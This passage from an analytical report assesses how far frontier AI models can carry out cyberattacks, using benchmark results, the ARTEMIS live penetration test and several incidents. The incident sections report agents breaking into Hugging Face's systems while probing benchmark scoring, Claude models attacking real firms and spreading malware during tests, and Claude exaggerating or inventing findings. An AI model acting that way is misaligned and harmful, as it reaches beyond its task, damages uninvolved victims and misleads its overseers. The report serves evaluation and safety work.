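FrontierCyber reports failures as well as successes, unlike OpenAI's expert-led tests. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges into four bands of estimated difficulty before any model attempted them. It based the estimates on features such as the system's complexity, how closely security researchers had already examined it, the strength of its protections and the number of steps an attack would probably need.

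| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 15% | 38% |

The difficulty predictions did not rank the challenges very well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Because the challenges have no known solution to measure, Irregular can only estimate their difficulty beforehand and adjust the estimate afterwards. It therefore advises readers to judge a model by the whole suite rather than by any single challenge.

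Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is also weak evidence of a limit on its abilities. If Astra had the same chance *p* of solving each one, independently of the others, it would fail all seven with probability (1 − *p*)⁷, which is above 5% for any *p* below about 35%. Astra might therefore be able to solve a substantial minority of such challenges and have failed these seven by chance. Some of the seven might also be impossible for any model to solve.

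Some of the challenges counted in the total of 86 use older software versions with known flaws, so they test only whether the model can exploit a flaw, not whether it can find a zero-day. Irregular labels these separately. The solved challenges also differ greatly in severity. In one, Astra found a flaw in a widely used database that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. In another, it found that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone could also change or delete them. Each counts as one success, although an attacker would value the database exploit far more.

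Comparisons over time need even more care because the products change. Irregular publishes its results for a dated snapshot, which fixes the set of challenges, the software versions and the scoring rules. Two runs on the same snapshot are comparable only if they happen at about the same time, since somebody may publish a relevant flaw in between.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how large the effect can be. It solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%, in its first assessment and 15% on the later snapshot. New challenges, newly public flaws or a better set-up could each explain the rise. Astra appears four times as successful as Sol if its score is compared with Sol's first one, but two and a half times as successful when both are compared on the same snapshot.

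### Searching real software with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview covered far more software. Carlini and colleagues placed each program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They had the model rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw, then started many separate runs on different files. In a final run, the model reviewed each report and discarded trivial findings.

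The model found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that they could not have known beforehand which run would succeed. They paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which also produced several dozen other findings. If several dozen means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500.

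Anthropic gives similar totals for FFmpeg, a widely used video library, where several hundred runs cost about $10,000. Such totals are more useful than a list of discoveries because they include the cost of unsuccessful runs. But nobody knows how many flaws there were, so the totals can't be used to work out how many the model missed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for defenders, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Some of these may have been in newer code, but the earlier search clearly had not shown that the browser was safe.

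The choice of targets also affects the results. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because software can confirm these automatically and the team knew them well. They report many other kinds of flaw, including ways to log in without a password, but could not verify those as reliably. Most of the work used open-source programs. For closed products, Mythos Preview first had to reconstruct approximate source code from the compiled program. It found exploitable flaws in these products too, but its success rate on one kind of target does not apply to the other.

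Carlini and colleagues also describe engineers without formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests that the model could help novices, but the account includes no comparison group and no count of failed attempts.

### From a flaw to an attacker's objective

Irregular gives three reasons why a real flaw may be useless to an attacker: the flawed code may not run in the product as organisations have set it up, the attacker may be unable to send any input to that code, or the flaw may not combine with others into a route to anything valuable. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into an end-to-end attack chain.

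In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview made one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity tiers and a handful in the next two, and it took complete control of the program on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers but never took control of a program. Counting only crashes would have made Mythos Preview look a little more than twice as capable as Opus 4.6 and would have missed its ability to take control of programs, which matters most for a threshold.

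The individual cases are just as uneven. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit because Linux's other defences blocked exploitation. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that combined two to four flaws to give a local user full control. It also found a flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines from the computer running them, but could not write a working exploit for it. An attacker could use the OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine remotely and disrupt a service, but not to steal data.

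Some of the most impressive results also involved people. Mythos Preview discovered flaws in several browsers and built the first part of each exploit by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. In one case, they produced a web page that gave the attacker access to the core of the visitor's operating system. This is strong evidence of what experts can achieve with the model, but the full attack cannot count as autonomous.

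### Giving smaller models the relevant code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability research, questioned how much of Anthropic's result depended on Mythos Preview. Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with some explanation of its role, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

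After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. They detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Only one model was right every time. Much of the perfect detection rate may therefore be due to models calling any suspicious code vulnerable, which the wording of the question probably encouraged.

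False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 harmless functions and one dangerous one. A model that always recognises the dangerous function but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false reports alongside the real one. The security blogger clearbluejar describes this problem in *System Over Model, Tested*, after using two open-weight models to search about 50 FreeBSD files for a flaw. The models appeared to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but the report was buried among false positives.

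The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that AISLE's models received detailed context, including which code to examine and hints about the flaw. Fort accepts part of this, writing that his tests show that much of the reasoning is widely available once someone has isolated the code, but not that small models could discover and exploit the flaw from start to finish. None of his models had tools or ran an exploit, so their attack plans remain untested.

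The replication is still useful for threshold decisions because it separates recognising a flaw from locating it. If cheap models can recognise a flaw, better scaffolding might provide much of what they need to locate it. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scanning pipeline that the company tested on both vulnerable and patched code, and clearbluejar reports finding the FreeBSD flaw with a small OpenAI model for under $100. A developer who tests a model with a single plain instruction could therefore underestimate what it can do inside a well-designed pipeline. However, all these replications looked for a flaw that the researchers already knew was there, and they provide little evidence about exploitation, where Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models.

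### Claims that outsiders cannot yet check

Testers cannot publish a flaw while millions of machines still have it. When Carlini and colleagues reported their results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of the withheld reports and exploits. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can confirm that it matches its hash and therefore existed in April. Until then, nobody can use the hash to verify what the document contains, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be empty.

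Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic is asking the public to trust it. The company has good reasons for secrecy, but Schneier's concern has merit because a developer has to make its threshold decision when the evidence is new, and outsiders can check that evidence only months later. Confidential review by an independent team would help, provided the team can rerun the exploits and see the failed attempts.

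The partial checks so far give stronger evidence that the flaws are real than that they are as severe as the model rated them. As of April, outside experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities, but that reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The severity ratings held up less well in the larger sample, though the 89% and 62.4% figures measure slightly different things.

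Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the programme began. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which the ledger listed 2,736. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

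Garrity takes the number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are genuine. Withdrawn findings make up 9% of all listed findings, which fits the claim well, but 55% of the cases that have ended in a fix or a withdrawal. The 55% figure may overstate the error rate, since a maintainer can usually reject a bad report faster than repair a real flaw. The ledger cannot settle the question, because the true error rate depends on the 2,096 reports that maintainers have received but not confirmed as fixed.

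The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did complete their review of five findings from Mythos Preview. Garrity reports that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why a threshold decision should rest on findings that a maintainer or independent expert has confirmed. This applies especially to OpenAI's exploit condition, which mentions severity.

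### After disclosure

Disclosure makes a finding easier to check but uses it up as a test of discovery, because the flaw becomes an N-day.

A model that exploits an N-day, a vulnerability that has already been patched, may still be dangerous. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that N-days are in some ways worse than zero-days, because the patch shows an attacker where to look. In the same study, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. The model produced eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. A result like this can count towards OpenAI's High threshold, but not towards the zero-day exploit condition in its Critical threshold.

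Keeping new flaws secret would preserve a discovery test but leave the product's users exposed, so testers need a continuing supply of new products and versions. They also have to test old and new models side by side each time, because a developer that skips the older model can't make the comparison after the patches are released. These requirements make laboratory tests on current products much more expensive to maintain than a fixed benchmark.

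## Compromise of live systems

Laboratory tests leave out most of what surrounds a product in a live system, such as staff, monitoring, forgotten machines and weak passwords. The evidence on live systems comes from a few authorised tests and several unauthorised break-ins.

### The ARTEMIS study

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compares ten security professionals with several AI agents on the same live network. The Stanford-led team used the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of them reachable from the public internet. The network was not uniformly hardened, but the university scanned it for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for repairing them.

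Each participant received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals earned $2,000 each and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days of access. The researchers also built their own scaffolding, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among subagents and a separate component checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

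Lin and colleagues scored each finding by its technical difficulty and its severity:

total score = sum over all findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight runs from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Technical complexity is *D* + *E* if the participant exploited the flaw, where *D* is the difficulty of detecting it and *E* is the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant only confirmed that the flaw existed, complexity is *D* − 0.2*E*. For example, if *D* were 3 and *E* were 5, a critical flaw would earn 8 + 8 = 16 points if exploited and 8 + 2 = 10 if only confirmed.

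| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

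The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its position doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. The GPT-5 version outscored five professionals, though one of them by only 0.2 points. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful significance tests, so a repeat could easily change the order.

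The scaffolding mattered as much as the model. On the university's systems, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent, an older scaffold. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the same two set-ups solved 48.6% and 45.9% of the tasks, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A tester who compared the scaffolds only on Cybench would have had no reason to prefer ARTEMIS. If that tester had then used CyAgent on the university's systems, they would have ranked GPT-5 below every professional. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early.

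ARTEMIS submitted more invalid findings than the human professionals did. Two of the better version's 11 findings were invalid, and the GPT-5 version submitted five invalid findings. Eight of the ten professionals submitted none. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. An attacker who relied on such reports would waste time trying to use access they didn't have.

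The untidiness of the network hurt the agents in some ways and helped them in others. Eight professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical remote console. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported only minor misconfigurations there. But both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that every professional had missed. The professionals missed it because its page would not open in a modern browser, which the agents did not need.

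Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed, and it found each of them in at least one trial. It therefore struggled mainly to notice flaws, not to exploit them. A person who supplied the right hint could have achieved considerably more with the agent than it achieved alone.

Lin and colleagues contrast $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 variant ran only GPT-5. The variant that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

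Safety measures removed much of the opposition a real attacker would face. The rules banned phishing and anything likely to cause an outage, lock people out of their accounts or destroy data. A researcher watched each agent continuously and could stop it. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how well the agents found and exploited flaws in a real network while its defenders let them through. The agents also had no single objective, so a high score did not require an end-to-end attack. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

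### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems under published rules and usually pays for valid reports. These programmes test AI tools on far more organisations than a single university. In 2025 XBOW, a company that sells an AI penetration tester, published the results of nearly 1,060 reports its system had submitted through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne.

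Organisations had fixed the flaws described in 130 of these reports, or about 12%, and acknowledged another 303. They had marked 208 as duplicates of earlier reports, 36 as not applicable, and 209 as informative, which usually means no repair is needed. Most of the rest were awaiting a decision. A duplicate can still show ability, because the tool may have found a real flaw that someone else had reported first.

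None of these figures is a success rate, because XBOW counted reports but not the systems its tool had searched without finding anything. XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission and software also filtered the tool's output, so the published numbers describe only what remained. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's work, credits its success to fixed automatic checks and advises against trusting a language model's claim to have found a vulnerability.

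The number of reports is an even worse measure of ability. The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, then saw a large increase in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026. Its engineers need 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, and they spend most of their review time on reports they close as informative or not applicable.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym tasks, and nobody had instructed them to attack the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production server. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrative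 access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in less than 13 hours.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents reproduced an attack on another worker, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Both models ran without OpenAI's production safeguards.

The evidence that the break-in happened is unusually good because Hugging Face and OpenAI kept separate records. Five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged responsibility, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run "end to end" by an autonomous AI system. OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's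 reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds an outside account of how the agents worked. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

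METR did not verify OpenAI's technical report, which it had not seen before publication. The investigators used AI tools for much of their reading, though they describe these tools as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR's work is therefore good evidence of how the agents cooperated and reasoned, but the list of compromised systems still depends on the two companies' accounts.

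The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Logs alone are weak evidence of what an attacker is trying to do, and investigators need to know that to decide whether an attack reached its objective.

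The intrusion is strong evidence of the autonomy that OpenAI's attack condition requires. The agents received a benchmark task and chose the target, the route and the intermediate goals themselves. It is less clear that Hugging Face was a hardened target. OpenAI writes that the incident showed agents could attack "hardened production environments", but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code, and that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not.

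Each view has some support. The agents started with user credentials they had found on the public internet, which required little skill. But those credentials alone did not give them access to the production systems, so they had to discover flaws in Hugging Face's infrastructure. To determine whether the target was hardened, an outside reviewer would need to know its patches, permissions and settings at the time.

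It is also unclear how much of the result to credit to a single model. Hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided the work, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in the wider experiment. An attacker with ten agents might not have managed the same attack. OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attempts but does not say how many, so no success rate can be calculated for one agent or for the group.

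The intrusion involved a company that could respond, which AISI's ranges lacked. Hugging Face detected the attack and contained it, but only after the agents had reached several clusters. The main phase ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and the weekend may have slowed the response.

### The break-ins Anthropic disclosed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during capture-the-flag tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and for much of each run they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

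In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. They extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software registry. The malware ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

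Anthropic investigated with Irregular, whose test environments the models had been using, so neither party was a disinterested reviewer. Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

These cases are much weaker evidence of skill than the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. The cases show that a model can break into a real organisation unaided, but they provide little evidence about its chances against a hardened one.

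Anthropic found the three incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In most of those runs the model presumably never tried to attack a real system, so its success rate per attempt could be far higher than six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

### The espionage campaign

In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody intended to attack a real organisation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a deliberate operation. The company detected it in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

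Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, writing exploits, testing stolen credentials and sorting data. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

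The division of time between the group and Claude understates the human contribution. Five minutes spent rejecting a bad plan may determine whether an attack succeeds, and the group had also built the software that coordinated Claude's work. Claude needed human checking because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

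Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. The public evidence does not settle this question. Anthropic argues that the request rate, at times several per second, proves that Claude was working autonomously. The rate shows that no person was typing each instruction, but conventional software could have sent a fixed series of requests just as quickly. To judge how many of the decisions Claude made, outsiders would need the transcripts or at least a record of each human intervention.

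Anthropic was also the only party to publish a direct investigation of the campaign, and it could see only the group's use of Claude. The group might have used other models or done further work by hand, so the number of confirmed intrusions is a minimum.

The campaign cannot meet a threshold that requires a model to act without human intervention. It is more relevant to thresholds for helping human attackers, especially Microsoft's, which covers expert and well-resourced ones. But nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have penetrated without Claude, so the campaign does not measure uplift. The group also relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools, so the campaign is weak evidence for any threshold that requires novel methods.

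### What a break-in can prove

A confirmed compromise proves that one attack was possible under the conditions in which it occurred. This refutes a claim that the model cannot attack real systems, but it does not establish how often the model would succeed or against what kinds of targets.

An attacker who is free to choose targets will usually end up with a weak one. Suppose a model can break into only one organisation in a thousand. If it tries *n* organisations and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 attempts. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one. Such a success is weak evidence that a model meets a threshold about hardened targets, though a low success rate may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care who the victim is.

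Failed attacks rarely leave a public record. The espionage campaign is a partial exception, because Anthropic gives the approximate number of targets. If the "handful" of successes means four or five, the attackers succeeded against about 15% of their targets. But Anthropic does not say how far they pursued each one, so an organisation they scanned briefly and abandoned may count the same as one that resisted for a week.

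Incidents can also understate what a model can do. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a better score, not to cause as much damage as possible, and Anthropic's research model stopped its attack voluntarily. A malicious operator could have pushed either further, so the point where an incident ended doesn't establish the limit of the model's capability, just as a failed laboratory run doesn't.

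Investigators can make an incident more useful as evidence by publishing the details a tester would record: the models and safeguards involved, the starting access, the number of agents and attempts, every human action, and the protections on the target. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied several of these, but neither gave a full count of attempts.

### Why an absence of incidents proves little

A model's ability appears in the public record only if someone uses it in an attack, the attack succeeds, the victim notices, and an investigator traces the attack to the model. Any of these steps can fail. Two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, and the incidents were discovered only because Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts. Hugging Face did notice, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company first reported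 the attack without knowing who was responsible.

The last step is even harder with an open-weight model, because anyone can run it on private hardware and the developer then has no transcripts to review.

Failed tests are more informative than an absence of incidents because testers know how many attempts they made. If a model fails 30 independent attempts on comparable live networks, its true success rate on such networks is probably below about 10%, since a model with a 10% rate would fail all 30 only 4% of the time. A year without reported incidents allows no such calculation because the number of attempts is unknown. Threshold decisions matter most before a model is released, when outsiders have normally had no opportunity to use it in attacks.

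### The case against requiring a live compromise

A developer could treat a threshold as reached only once a model had compromised a live system. The most basic objection is that the safeguards would then come too late to protect the first victim.

Computer-crime laws are another obstacle. In many countries they prohibit accessing a system without authorisation, even if the tester has good intentions. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to the police before it knew that the attacker was a company running an evaluation. Testing can be lawful if the system's owner consents. Lin and colleagues worked under the university's vulnerability disclosure policy, which protected participants who followed its rules, and an ethics board had approved the study.

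However, one owner's consent does not cover other people's systems that are connected to a live network. Lin and colleagues therefore put cloud providers and outside suppliers off limits. An autonomous agent may not stay within such limits. Mythos 5's malware reached 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the exercise, and the Hugging Face agents also used an account and an application belonging to users of two other services. An organisation also cannot easily get consent from everyone whose data it holds. In a hospital or a power network, a mistake could injure people who did not know about the test.

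Live tests are also hard to repeat. The university repaired every vulnerability before Lin and colleagues published their results, so researchers cannot test a newer model on the same network. A change in the success rate might reflect these repairs, staff turnover or software updates rather than the model's capability. A live test with ten professionals and constant supervision also takes far more organisation than another batch of benchmark tasks.

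These safety measures work against the purpose of testing on a live system. If IT staff know about the test and let suspicious actions through, the test provides little evidence about whether defenders would detect the agent. If they treat the agent as a real intruder, they may shut down services or call the police. A developer that required live evidence would probably get a carefully restricted test like the ARTEMIS study, which falls well short of a compromise by a determined attacker.

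### What only live systems can show

The best argument for live testing is that real systems have flaws that a range designer might not think of. Lin and colleagues note that most real breaches involve reused passwords, chains of misconfigurations, deceived users and unpatched software. Designers can imitate these problems, but probably none would have thought to include a server that ten professionals failed to compromise because their browsers were too modern, or users who had left working credentials in a public dataset.

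Real defenders are hard to imitate because they know which behaviour is normal on their network and divide their attention between defending it and other work. Only a test or an incident that involves them can show whether a model would get past them.

This argument justifies authorised live tests as additional evidence, but it doesn't answer the objections to requiring a live compromise. Better tests are possible within the law. A system's owner could tell only a few senior managers about the test, leave the security team to respond as usual, and have the managers step in if the agent nears a critical service or staff begin to shut one down. Testers could then record when the team noticed the attack and how it responded. A developer would need to run such tests at several organisations of different kinds before it could estimate a success rate.

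Lin and colleagues suggest building runnable replicas of live environments, which testers could attack repeatedly and for longer. A replica could preserve the old servers, odd permissions and accumulated mistakes of a real network without endangering its users. It could not reproduce the users or the security team, so testers would not face the resistance those people create in a live system.

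## Whether task scores predict complete attacks

If scores on isolated tasks reliably predicted success at complete attacks, a developer could make threshold decisions without lengthy tests on a cyber range or access to a live system. Results from GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, allow a partial check, because testers ran both models on several kinds of task and on Zero Energy, the hardened cyber range.

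### Sol and Astra compared

The Zero Energy results in the table come from AISI. The others come from OpenAI's system card for Astra, which includes Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Work out what compiled programs do | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kinds that contain AI models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
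| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios | 6 of 10 solved at least once | 9 of 10 solved at least once |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy | Take over part of a hardened network | No successful attempt | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Astra scored higher than Sol on all four other tests, so any of them would have correctly predicted which model would do better on Zero Energy, but none would have predicted by how much. CyScenarioBench is probably the closest to Zero Energy, since it also tests long attacks. Astra averaged a 59% success rate on it and Sol 27%. There was no good reason to expect these rates to carry over, because the tests differ in difficulty. If they had, Sol would probably have solved Zero Energy occasionally, and Astra would have had only a 0.3% chance of succeeding in all eleven runs.

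Short tasks would have been even less useful as predictors. On Irregular's suite of isolated challenges, Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in vulnerability research and exploitation, while Astra averaged 100% in both. A tester who had seen only the six-point gap in network attacks might have expected the two models to perform about equally well on a simulated network. A tester who knew of Irregular's finding that Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target might even have expected Astra to fail.

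How large the gap looks also depends on how the tester expresses it. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved less than one and a half times as many programs as Sol, but it left only 2 unsolved, compared with Sol's 82. On Sandbox Bench, Astra had ten times as many successes as Sol. It broke four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs), but only five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. If OpenAI had included more runtimes and fewer parsers, Astra would probably have scored higher with the same ability.

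Astra's efficiency may have been a better clue than its scores to how it would perform in a complete attack. On SRE-Bench, it used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much. A model that wastes less of its budget can get further in a long attack, but this doesn't show that Sol fell short on Zero Energy because it was less efficient.

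Forecasts based on trends in task scores have also been too low. AISI estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that projection too. AISI's incorrect forecast that Zero Energy would last through 2026 fits the same pattern, although the forecast may predate Astra's task scores.

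### What two models cannot establish

With only two models, every measure that rose from Sol to Astra appears to predict success on Zero Energy perfectly, even irrelevant ones such as release date. The comparison also doesn't show what score a model needs to succeed. A model that averaged 40% on CyScenarioBench might solve Zero Energy every time, half the time or never.

Sol and Astra also come from the same company and probably share much of their training. A model from another developer could be excellent at analysing programs but poor at keeping track of a two-day attack, so its SRE-Bench score would overstate its ability to complete one. Astra's true success rate is also uncertain. It succeeded in all eleven attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 76% would do the same about 5% of the time.

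A third model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved Zero Energy in every run, but much faster than GPT-6 Astra. SRE-Bench scores could hardly have predicted this improvement because GPT-6 Astra had already solved all but two of the benchmark's programs.

In AISI's April 2026 tests, two models from different developers had similar task scores and similar results on a range. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest isolated tasks and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended 32-step range.

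However, AISI had reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks earlier that month. If both figures come from the same tasks, the model's score varied more between reports than it differed from GPT-5.5's. If AISI had changed the tasks, the figures aren't comparable. Either way, the small difference between the two models is weak evidence of which would complete a range more often.

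To show that a task score predicts complete attacks, researchers would need results from many models, including several that succeed on a cyber range only some of the time. They would also need to record their predictions before testing the models on the range. Otherwise, they could search dozens of benchmarks for one that happened to fit the results.

### The arithmetic of long attacks

AISI builds many of its ranges as sequences of vulnerabilities that the model has to exploit in order. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a sequence is the success rate per step raised to the number of steps. For 32 steps, a 90% success rate per step gives a chance of about 3% (0.9³²), and a 99% rate gives about 72%.

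Retries can produce the same improvement. A model that succeeds at a step 90% of the time fails two independent attempts 1% of the time, so one retry raises its success rate on that step to 99%. The table shows the chance of completing all 32 steps when the model can attempt each step one, two or three times.

| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
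| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

This could explain why Sol and Astra were so close on short tasks and so far apart on Zero Energy. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% makes a complete 32-step attack about 21 times as likely. Learning to notice and repair mistakes could have a similar effect without improving the model's first attempts, so testers who measure only first attempts would miss it.

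But the formula gives poor predictions if testers simply insert a benchmark score. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks, which would imply a chance of about 1 in 24,000 of completing The Last Ones. The model completed the range in three of ten attempts. Most steps in an attack are presumably much easier than an expert-level task, and the model could retry the ones it failed.

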